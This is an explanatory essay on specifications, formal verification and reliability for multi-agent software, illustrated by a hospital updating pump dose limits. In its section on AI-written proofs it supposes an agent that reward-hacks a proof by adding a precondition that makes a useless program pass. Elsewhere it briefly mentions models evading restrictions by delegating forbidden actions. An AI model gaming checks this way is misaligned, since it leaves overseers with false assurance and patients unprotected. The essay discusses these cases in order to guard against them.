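One response is to engineer the process that produces software instead of the software itself. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) describes a possible future in which a company writes its whole way of working into documents and procedures that agents can carry out. These form an "engine" that builds and updates software from people's requests, and human engineers maintain it. When a product has a defect, they find and repair the procedure that caused it. They also test and version procedures as strictly as code.

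Researchers were already treating software processes as a kind of software in 1987. According to Frattini and colleagues, people had to fill the gaps in the older process descriptions, whereas agents fill the gaps themselves. This makes the engine possible but also limits how far anyone can trust it.

Four industry practitioners rated how plausible the scenario was. Three, including the head of AI transformation at a medical technology company, gave it the top score, which meant only that it might possibly happen. Two said that parts of the industry already work this way. The fourth, who leads AI engineering at a car company, gave it two out of five, arguing that engineers know things they cannot put into words. His or her objection is more informative than the others' approval, because three of the four have jobs devoted to AI and one author both presented the idea and collected the scores.

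The proposal has a precedent in chemical engineering, where people design the process that makes a product. It would also encourage codification. If the hospital corrects its written procedure for converting units, every later table benefits, whereas correcting a wrong limit fixes only one table. But drug manufacturers still test their batches, and patients depend on the table in the pump, however good the process that produced it. Frattini and colleagues say that safety-critical systems may follow "later, if at all".

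One interviewee wanted the engine to be as reliable as a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler starts from a language with exact rules, so people can check its output against them. Pennsylvania's transport department requires its engineers to use similar software for simple bridges, which turns a statement of the problem into finished drawings. The software covers spans of 18 to 200 feet and arrived some 250 years after the first tables of materials. An engine for drug tables could be just as narrow, but someone would first have to state exactly what a correct table is before anyone could check its work.

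## Specification: saying what a team of agents must do

A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough for people to judge the system's behaviour against it. "Update the dose limits safely" doesn't qualify, because two pharmacists could read the same finished table and disagree about whether the agents had complied.

### The world and the machine

The British software consultant Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine that developers build from the environment where they install it. A requirement is a condition in the environment that the customer wants to make true. People who order a lift controller want the lift to come when someone presses the button. The controller can only switch the motor and read a sensor near each floor, but this is enough because the rest of the lift behaves in known ways. In Jackson's example,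 the sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so the controller should switch off the motor when the sensor turns on.

For Jackson, a specification may mention only events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as the motor switch and the sensor. He writes the relationship as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S is the specification, and E is a set of facts about the environment. The formula means that R follows from E and S without any further knowledge of the environment. R and S express wishes, while E has to be true already.

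The developer of the hospital's agents has to take the pumps and the nurses as given, so they belong to the environment. The requirement is that no patient comes to harm because someone mistypes a dose. The specification can cover only what the agents and their harness handle, including the committee's document, the draft table and the pharmacist's approval. Everything else depends on E, including nurses rechecking the dose when they hear an alarm. If nurses habitually override the alarm, the agents can meet their specification and a patient can still receive ten times the right dose. Jackson attributes many computer failures to mistakes of this kind, in which the software meets its specification and the results "may be disastrous". *Engineering and Software Engineering* applies the same reasoning to radiotherapy, where developers have to study the equipment and also how staff position patients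 and how oncologists prescribe.

Validation means checking that a specification describes what people need. The reviewer agent only compares the draft with the committee's document, so it would pass a draft that accurately copied a wrong limit from that document.

Agents also raise a problem that Jackson did not have to consider, because they receive instructions in English and have to work out what would satisfy them. In conventional software, a programmer turns the specification into code, and the programming language fixes what the code means. If a developer tells an agent only to "update the dose limits safely", the model's interpretation during the run in effect becomes the specification, and it may be different next time.

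### Deciding what to build

Fred Brooks, who had managed OS/360, thought that writing a good specification was harder than writing the program. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which come from working out its interlocking concepts, and accidental ones, which come from expressing those concepts in a form a computer can run. Better programming languages had already removed many of the accidental difficulties. Removing the rest could make programmers ten times as productive only if those difficulties still took up more than nine-tenths of all effort. Brooks called "deciding precisely what to build" the hardest single part, because clients do not know what they want and usually do not know which questions they have to answer.

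Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to change this, and could hardly imagine how programs that generate other programs from a description could spread beyond narrow fields such as sorting. Agents now do this routinely, so he underestimated the technique. But where they succeed still fits his main claim. METR's results suggest that agents do best on tasks where a program can check the result, which means somebody has already decided what counts as right.

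Agents can also help with the essential part. An agent might notice that the committee's new morphine limit doesn't mention the children's ward, and ask about it. The committee still has to answer, however capable the agent is, because the answer depends on what risk the hospital will accept on a patient's behalf.

### Instructions in English

In the late 1970s, Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* gave two main arguments against programming computers in people's own language. The first is that formal notation rules out many kinds of nonsense, whereas English makes it easy to write "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". The second is that a more natural interface may not save work, because communicating across it also takes work, and a change meant to help people can create more work on both sides. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in English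 would be as hard to build as to use.

They were difficult to make, but millions of people find them easy to use. The first argument has held up better. "The adult limit is 5" is grammatical, but a pump can't act on it because it lacks a unit and a period of time. A form with a required unit field would reject it. Developers also have the extra work Dijkstra predicted, because after writing a prompt they have to test whether the model interprets it as they intended.

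Familiar words can also mislead the person checking them. In an earlier note, Dijkstra warned that someone who understands a problem but not programming will probably approve a program written in everyday words as soon as they recognise the problem. A pharmacist who reads "check that every limit is clinically appropriate" in the reviewer agent's prompt may well approve it without learning what the agent will compare.

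The hospital can still use English rather than symbols where the committee needs to discuss its reasons. But when one of the two worker agents hands its results to the other, it can instead use a record with fixed fields for drug, number, unit, patient group and source page, which would expose a missing unit before it reached the table.

### Who understands the system

Peter Naur, who co-edited the Garmisch report, came to believe that the most important product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which no document could hold. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) calls this understanding a theory. Programmers who have it can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, justify its design, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

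Naur's main example is a compiler that a second team wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The original team gave them the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice. In several major cases, the second team still proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities they could have used. The original team saw the problem instantly. Other programmers later took over without the original team's help. After about ten years, their additions had made the old structure useless, though it was still visible. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it continues to run. He thought nobody could revive one from its documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

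Naur's evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. He relied on two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, though he criticised advocates of programming methods for never running controlled experiments. His account is still useful for thinking about agents, which are usually in the same position as the compiler's last maintainers. An agent starts a run with the code, its instructions and whatever notes the harness has saved, and it can't ask the people who made the original decisions.

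Naur took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that someone with a theory can do something, explain it and answer questions about it. A capable agent can do much of this after reading a program, so Naur was probably wrong to think that only humans could hold a theory. But the hospital cannot rely on the agent to keep the theory, because the run ends and the supplier replaces the model. The agent's explanation may also be a plausible guess about somebody else's reasons. Suppose one ward has an unusually low limit for potassium because its older pumps round up. An agent asked about the limit might suggest that the patients there have weak kidneys. If the pharmacist who chose the limit has left and nobody wrote down the reason, the next update may remove the limit.

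Who understands the system depends on how the team works. Developers who follow Osmani's rule and reject code they cannot explain will understand the code they accept. A team that accepts any code that passes the tests may end up with nobody who understands it. The engineers in Frattini's proposed "engine" would understand the process better than its product. A hospital should be able to name a person who can explain each rule in the system.

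Agents make Naur's advice to start afresh much easier to follow, since they could rebuild the hospital's whole updating program in a day or so. But the new version would preserve only what people had written down or tested. It could lose anything the old version did well because its builders understood the wards, so a good specification is more valuable when rebuilding is easy.

### What developers use as specifications

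In most agent systems, the specification is spread across prompts, role descriptions, tool permissions, tests, workflow rules and written policies. Feldt and colleagues arrange such artefacts in six rings, with code at the centre, followed by prompts, workflows, controls such as monitoring, an organisation's routines, and finally laws and institutions. The further out an artefact is, the more its effect depends on how a person or a model interprets it.

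The same rule can appear in more than one ring. "Do not change the live table" might be a sentence in a worker agent's prompt or, as at the hospital, a restriction built into its file editor. The restriction works even if the model would ignore the sentence, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the file. Tests are as exact as permissions but cover only the cases somebody thought of. A written policy may cover every case but leave its key words undefined.

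Feldt and colleagues suggest identifying the most important ring by asking of each one whether the system's value would collapse if its artefact were removed or badly designed. This question can mislead when safety is at stake, because without the pharmacist's approval step, the hospital would get its tables faster and might see no loss of value for months.

### Judgement where instructions run out

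No set of rules covers every situation, so model developers must decide what a model should do in the rest. OpenAI publishes its answer in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) defends the use of explicit rules, some of which are hard limits and others defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI wanted the rules to be clear enough that one reader could write a reply that follows or breaks them and another could tell which. It also argues that ambiguity does more harm as models act more independently.

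OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) sums up the change as asking the model to grasp what people want rather than follow their instructions word for word.

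The pumps show why this is attractive. Suppose a misprint in the committee's document makes one limit ten times the old one. An agent told to "copy every limit exactly" will copy the error. An agent that quietly corrects it makes a medical decision without knowing whether the increase was deliberate. The revised Spec rejects both. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises purely literal obedience but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them, so the hospital's agent would stop and ask about the limit.

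Relying on an agent's judgement makes its behaviour harder for other people to check. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules for its own models, but *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) concedes that judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It says clear rules make most sense in certain cases, including those where errors are severe, and dose limits are a good example. A short program can check whether an agent copied thirty limits correctly. Checking whether it queried the right ones takes an expert, who has to decide which limits deserved a query and penalise needless queries, because otherwise an agent that questioned everything would get full marks.

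Examples can make a standard of judgement clearer, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. OpenAI has published a set of tests based on the Spec and admits that its models do not yet fully follow it. It says one reason is that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

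Mowshowitz also reports two changes that affect agents directly. Under a new note, a model may not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, which matters when a coordinator can pass work to agents with other permissions. But users can now explicitly override the principle about controlling side effects. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat the supplier's document as its own specification. It can use the model's judgement to raise questions and let the harness enforce the limits on what the agents may do.

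### Rewriting "update the dose limits safely"

Jackson gives two forms for the statements in a finished specification. One requires the machine to bring about an event e within a set time whenever a condition c holds, and the other requires it to prevent e as long as c holds. The machine must control e and be able to tell, from the events and states it has shared with the environment so far, whether c is true. "Safe" fails this test because the agents cannot tell from their files whether a dose is safe.

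A pump's drug library can hold a drug's concentration, dose range, dose per unit of time and duration, as *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains. For a simple table of limits, the hospital might replace its instruction with five statements.

| Subject | Checkable statement | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Do not permit release if any new limit differs from the committee's figure after conversion, or any lower limit exceeds the upper one. | Whether the committee's figure is right |
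| Unit | Do not permit release if any limit lacks a unit or has one the pump does not use for that drug. | Whether the committee wrote "milligrams" where it meant "micrograms" |
| Patient group | Do not permit release if any row lacks a group from the hospital's approved list. | Which group a 16-year-old weighing 90 kg belongs to |
| Other drugs | Do not permit release if any row outside the thirty drugs has changed. | Whether the old rows are still suitable |
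| Approval | Do not permit release until a named pharmacist has approved this exact version. | Whether the pharmacist read it carefully |

Ordinary software can check all five once a person has confirmed a structured list of the committee's figures. If an agent extracts the list and nobody confirms it, the first check shows only that two files agree.

The third row illustrates a problem that Jackson describes with the word "flight". Airline staff use the word without difficulty, but a developer has to know whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Jackson advises building descriptions from terms that people can recognise reliably and using those to define the other terms. The hospital could define its patient groups by age and weight, and decide which takes precedence when they conflict.

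Some requirements can't be met just by writing a better table. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No controller can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because it can't tell who pressed the button. Pumps are similarly limited, because, as *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* points out, they rely on the user to enter the infusion correctly and connect it to the right patient. To prevent patient mix-ups, the hospital would have to change the environment, perhaps by adding bedside barcode scanners.

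The committee's figures also need validation. Brooks thought clients could not fully specify a product until they had tried some versions of it, and a hospital can try out dose limits without risking a patient. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 601 medication errors reported in a neonatal intensive care unit and found 21 that involved a wrong infusion rate, including near misses. The researchers used these 21 to design 226 test cases, with rates two, five and ten times too high and rates meant for a different drug. Before anyone used the proposed limits, they tested them on pumps programmed for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg.

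To write tests like these, the committee has to make a choice that the word "safely" had hidden. An upper limit of three times the usual rate catches a tenfold error but lets a doubled dose through. A tighter limit catches both, but it also sets off more alarms for babies who need a high dose. Once the committee has chosen, a developer can test the checking software against its decision, or try to prove that the software will never release a table that breaks the rules. Some critics of formal proof have argued, however, that the specifications of real programs are too complex for such proofs.

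## Proof: the dispute over formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. Unlike a test, which shows what a program does with one input, a proof covers every input the specification allows.

### A small proof

Suppose an infusion pump stores an upper limit for a drug, and a nurse enters a rate. A one-line program sets the rate at which the pump will run:

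if entered > limit then rate := 0 else rate := entered

The symbol := means "becomes". Anyone who wants to prove something about this program has to state a precondition, which must be true before it starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. Here the claim is

{limit ≥ 0} program {rate ≤ limit}

with the precondition on the left and the postcondition on the right. If the nurse enters a number above the limit, the program sets the rate to 0. The precondition guarantees that 0 is no higher than the limit, so the postcondition holds. If the nurse enters anything else, that number is at or below the limit and becomes the rate, so the postcondition holds again. These cases cover every possible pair of numbers, which is more than anyone could test.

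The proof fails without its precondition. If a faulty table contained a limit of −1, the program could set the rate to 0, which is above the limit. The postcondition is also too weak, because a program that always set the rate to 0 would satisfy it even though no patient would receive any drug. A better specification would add that the rate must equal the entered number whenever that number is within the limit.

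Programs that repeat steps are harder to verify because nobody can list every possible run. The usual method is to find a statement that is true each time the program reaches a certain point in the loop. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each used this method on a small program long before Robert Floyd published a general version in 1967. By the late 1970s, the method's advocates hoped to verify the software that people actually used.

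### Why people believe theorems

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They thought its advocates had misunderstood mathematics. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because it survives discussion, review and use, and rarely because they have checked a chain of formal steps. Someone explains an idea to colleagues and writes it up if they find it plausible. Referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work.

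Errors in mathematical proofs can also go unnoticed. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues give another example, in which American and Japanese groups announced contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in either. The Japanese group conceded only after a third proof supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues concluded that such errors are corrected by other mathematicians rather than by formal logic, and that nobody would ever correct proofs about programs in this way.

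Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, replied that he did not believe the correctness of a theorem was something to be "decided by a general election". His letter appeared with a dozen or so others in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. He compared programmers who relied on tests to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. But he asked only that people who published programs convince readers that the programs were correct, by the ordinary human standards of mathematicians.

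Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, offer a better answer, which they take from the science writer Dana Mackenzie: a proof certifies that a statement is true and also explains why. People used to do both with one text, but a computer can now do the certifying, and sometimes it must because the social process of review is not enough. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on a large amount of computation. After three years, the reviewers believed it was right but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales started a project to have a computer check the whole argument.

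Forty years later, in *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) has "mixed feeling" about the old paper but still holds that a great proof has to explain something. He contrasts Hales's result with Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. Other mathematicians understood her proof within days, and within a week it had helped them and Viazovska solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

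That is a good argument about mathematics, but people want something else from software. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, compares a program proof to a building inspector's report. The owner of a new house wants a good reason to believe that someone competent checked all the tedious details, not insight into the wiring. A hospital buying pump software wants the same assurance.

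### Too long and too dull to read

De Millo and colleagues also thought that program proofs were too long and shallow for anyone to read. They argued that proving even a "puny program" could take dozens of pages without "a spark of wit", and that colleagues would not want to hear about such a proof.

W.D. Maurer, who taught program verification at George Washington University, answered with a story. A colleague could not work out why a short sorting program ever finished. The program goes through a list of 100 numbers, comparing the number at position I with the next one. If they are in order, it moves forward one place. If not, it swaps them and steps back one place, or forward if it is already at the start. Because I goes up and down, the value of I does not show that the program is making progress. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of the answer, and he rushed back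 to explain it.

His idea was to count U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and to watch the quantity

2U − I + 99

The quantity can't be negative, because I is at most 99 while the loop is running. If the program makes no swap, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. If it swaps two numbers and steps back, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. If it swaps at the start of the list and moves forward, the quantity falls by 3. A whole number that falls on every pass and never drops below zero can fall only a finite number of times, so the program must stop.

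The three authors replied that Maurer's account supported their argument. He could think about the program while driving, they said, because it was interesting and had eleven lines. They doubted he would do the same for a report-writing program in a company's accounts software, which in their experience was valuable but "very boring".

They were probably right about that, but Maurer had another reply that did not depend on anyone being interested. He pointed out that people trust compilers although nobody reads the machine code they produce, and he hoped people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He estimated that a computer of the time, at a million instructions per second, could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell's laborious attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours.

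De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They predicted that this would never happen with a real program, because every complex thing people make is imperfect. They also warned that it would be dangerous if it did, because designers who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, the failure is massive. They called this the Titanic effect, and quoted the designers of the programming language Euclid, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

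The prediction was wrong, but the warning is still useful. A hospital that had proved its release software correct might decide it no longer needed a pharmacist to approve each table of dose limits, even though the pharmacist may notice errors the proof didn't cover.

### Specifications, changes and large systems

De Millo and colleagues wrote that real specifications are "long and complex and peculiar". The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. The step from what people want to a formal specification also has to be informal, so no proof can cover it. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, added in a letter that a specification exact enough for a machine is a kind of program and just as likely to contain mistakes.

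Maurer largely conceded this. He distinguished a program that meets its specification from a specification that meets its users' needs, and said that "we have no way of proving what users want". A survey cited in another letter, from Richard Hill of a market research company, suggested how much this matters. In the 69 organisations surveyed, work on existing software took about half of all staff hours. Of those hours, 40 per cent went on improvements users had asked for, and only 17 per cent on fixing faults. In 2019 Lipton was still asking, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

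Nobody verifies the specification itself, so the people who will depend on it need to validate it. But this objection is much weaker when the specification is far shorter than the program. The specification for a sorting program requires it to return the same items in order, however complicated its method. The hospital's release check has five statements, which a pharmacist could discuss in one meeting.

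De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differed by a single line, since every programmer knows that a tiny change can wreck a large system. Maurer called this one of the most important fallacies in their paper. Programmers divide a program into subroutines, each with its own precondition and postcondition, and the proof of the main program uses only those conditions. If someone rewrites the hospital's unit converter and proves that it still meets its conditions, the proofs of everything else remain valid. A main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and most changes affect only a few of them. This works as long as the conditions stay the same. If the committee wants a new kind of limit, people have to change the specification and redo more of the proofs.

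The last main argument in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was that success with small programs would not carry over to large ones. Looking after a sleeping child for an hour, the paper said, does not scale up to raising a family of ten. It estimated that more than half the code in a real system consisted of user interfaces and error messages, which it considered unverifiable, and noted that nobody had verified a business system that printed real cheques. Maurer offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000. He admitted this was not worth the money, and said program proof had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive".

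### What seL4 and CompCert proved

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and hardware. Klein (2009) and his team proved that its code, written in the programming language C, matches its specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how the team later extended the proof to the binary code the processor runs, and proved that the kernel enforces its access rules.

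seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved, including about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, which people have reviewed by hand. The proof also assumes that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. Such a list is a major advantage of formal verification because reviewers can concentrate on a few definite assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code.

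The team still tests the kernel. When Paulson asked Klein what they test, Klein's answer included unproved code, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, speed, and how the kernel works with other software (Paulson 2025, *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*). They even test proved code, to confirm that it does what people intended.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. A faulty compiler can make a program misbehave even if its source code was proved correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that one version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255. The compiled program evaluated the comparison as true. The small pump program depends on this kind of comparison.

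Yang and colleagues found such bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program.

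CompCert also mistranslated programs, but only because of bugs in parts that its developers had not proved. Lipton (2019), in *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quotes Yang and colleagues' finding that CompCert was the only compiler with no bugs in its middle section, which reworks a program to make it run faster. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it was also the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find any mistranslation.

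Later tests favour CompCert less clearly. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million random programs through a newer version of CompCert and found no bugs, but the same programs exposed only one in GCC. A second million exposed none in CompCert, GCC or a third compiler, Clang. GCC's developers had fixed most of the bugs that Csmith reported, so Csmith's random programs had probably become a weak test. The 2011 comparison, made before GCC had so many of these fixes, is better evidence of what the proof achieved.

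De Millo and colleagues had insisted on the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for real work, even for air traffic control. seL4 and CompCert refute this, but both do technical jobs that specialists can state exactly, unlike a railway payroll. The Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis, whom Lipton quoted in 2019, still called the verification of large software systems "a rarity". De Millo and Lipton defended their paper again at a 2021 debate. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) reports that both speakers and the moderator agreed.

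### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer thought the three authors had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs running on computers, which are physical. A chip can overheat, and people can learn how a physical object will behave only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

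Ten researchers wrote an angry letter, which appeared in Communications of the ACM's *Editorial Process Verification*. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that it attacked a parody, since he cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Dijkstra and Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made that promise in their writings. Hoare had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce from a program's text every consequence of running it in a given environment.

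Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought that both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it represents. A proof is about a model of the computer, so what it shows about the real machine depends on how well the model matches it. The same is true of all applied mathematics, including the calculations behind bridges, so if Fetzer's objection ruled out program verification, it would also rule out most of engineering. Computers match their models unusually well because people build them to do so.

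Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a shorter refutation. Any program meets a specification that is always true, and the proof takes one step. This disproves the claim that verification is impossible, although the proof would be useless.

Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing completely. He adds that testing has a serious weakness too. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill. A computer system is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Proof can rule out such a fault in the program, and testing can reveal that the real machine differs from the model.

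Barwise worried more about the computer's users. He called modelling the machine "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the users, whose beliefs, habits and abilities all affect the outcome. A proof about the pump program doesn't cover the case where a nurse enters a permitted rate for the wrong patient.

### Proofs written by AI

Cost was the most practical objection to formal proof, and AI is removing much of it. Asperti and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate by Hales that turning one printed page of textbook mathematics into a form a computer can check took a week's work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, a problem with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's report that month, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

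Formal proof suits unreliable agents unusually well because a small checking program accepts or rejects every step, whereas somebody has to judge whether an ordinary program is right. As Recto explains, the reader has to trust only that checker, which its developers keep as simple as possible. It doesn't matter how often the agent failed before it succeeded, or whether it understood the proof. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in verification partly to agents, since people need some other assurance about code they no longer fully understand.

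Success with theorems does not carry over directly to software, for a reason De Millo and colleagues gave in 1979. Mathematicians had agreed on a statement of the fluid-flow problem long before the agents started, but most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. Even a tiny program's statement can be flawed. Wayne runs a collection of proved versions of "leftpad", a function that adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. His *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) discusses an article arguing that most of them have bugs.

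De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. Maurer thought they were undervaluing the mathematical half of the work, but agents make the point more serious. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write the pump program, specify it and get the proof accepted. The agent could add a precondition that the nurse never enters a number above the limit. A program that copied the entered number would then pass the checker, but it wouldn't enforce the limit if the nurse entered a higher number. This would be reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure used to judge the work without doing the intended work. The hospital should therefore have a person approve the specification, including its preconditions, and store it where the agent writing the proof can't change it.

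In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding. De Millo and colleagues held much the same view, and quoted the mathematician Yuri Manin that a good proof "makes us wiser".

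The 1979 paper also inferred that a proof nobody reads is worthless, but this doesn't follow. A hospital can benefit from knowing that its software will never release an unapproved table, even if nobody learns anything from the proof. For the reasons Naur gave, the hospital still needs people who understand what the proof establishes and how the system works, because they will have to decide what to change when the hospital's needs change.

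### What the hospital could prove about its agents

Proving something about a system that contains a language model means assuming that the model might produce any output. A property that holds under that assumption does not depend on what the model outputs.

Permissions are the easiest case. The hospital could prove that no sequence of requests from the worker agents can change the live table, because none of their tools can write to it. The proof has to cover every tool, so it no longer applies if a developer later gives a worker a general-purpose command line.

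Agents could also write the unit converter and the release check, with a proof that each meets its specification. The release check's precondition would be that a person has confirmed the list of the committee's figures.

Developers can also prove properties of the order of messages between agents. A developer can describe the process as a few states, such as drafting, review, awaiting approval and released, and list every permitted move between them. The developer can then prove that every route to release passes through a pharmacist's approval of the exact version being released, and that any later edit sends the table back to review. If the harness allows at most five rounds of review, the number of rounds left serves as Maurer's quantity. It falls with each round and can't go below zero, so the agents can't keep reviewing forever.

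A spending limit needs more care than it seems to. Suppose the budget is B, the agents have spent S, and the next call to a model could cost at most c. The harness allows the call only if

S + c ≤ B

This is enough to guarantee that S never exceeds B with one agent, but it can fail with two. If the budget is $100, the agents have spent $90, and each wants to make a call that could cost $8, the harness may check both requests at the same moment and approve both, because either call alone would bring the total to at most $98. Together they could bring it to $106. To prevent this, the harness has to reserve the $8 for the first agent before it checks the second agent's request. Tests could easily miss this fault because it appears only when two requests arrive at almost the same time, but anyone trying to prove that the limit holds would run into it.

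For some of the model's own work, the hospital can check each result instead of proving anything about the model. The seL4 team used an automatic tool to verify the compiler's translation of their kernel, rather than proving that the compiler always translates correctly. Similarly, a program proved correct can compare every limit in a draft with the confirmed list, so nobody has to prove that the worker agent always copies correctly.

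This approach fails where nobody can define a correct result exactly, as when an agent has to decide which limits to query. Even with a formal definition, nobody yet knows how to prove that a large language model will recognise every case. The same is true of the summary the pharmacist reads, which could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important change. For these parts of the system, the hospital has to measure how often the agents fail by giving them documents with known errors and counting what they miss.

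## Reliability: what testing and operation can show

Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, admitted in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) that software had become fairly dependable without proof. Twenty years earlier, he recalled, it had been reasonable to expect unreliable components to limit the size of programs. Yet telephone exchanges were now running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare cited an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only about ten. Most of those came from wrong dose calculations in radiotherapy, which is close to the work of the hospital's agents.

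Hoare's explanation had five parts: management, testing, debugging, programming method and over-engineering. Good managers held reviews at which designers had to convince their colleagues before a project could move on. Programming methods had improved, partly because of research on proof. Programmers had learned to avoid tangled jumps from one part of a program to another, and to use compilers that reject values of the wrong type. They also over-engineered, much as a builder makes a beam stronger than the expected load requires. For example, telephone companies ran programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values, which lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare warned against doing this in air traffic control, where each lost record would represent an aircraft.

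He found debugging more puzzling, because fixing errors one at a time leaves their source in place and ought to fail. He suspected that it works because a few bugs cause failures immediately and a great many hardly ever do. If each error that turns up in a mature system would recur only once in 5,000 years, and users find a hundred such errors a year, the code must contain about half a million of them. People live with it comfortably until a new version arrives and the error rate jumps.

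### Testing the method

Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Hoare drew on quality control to argue that factories still test their products in order to test the method that made them. When a factory finds a faulty part, it looks for the cause in the production line. If a program passes severe tests on its first attempt, and the tests were planned before the code was written, it is hard to believe that the programmers' methods are bad. Hoare thought the most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of testing and deadlines.

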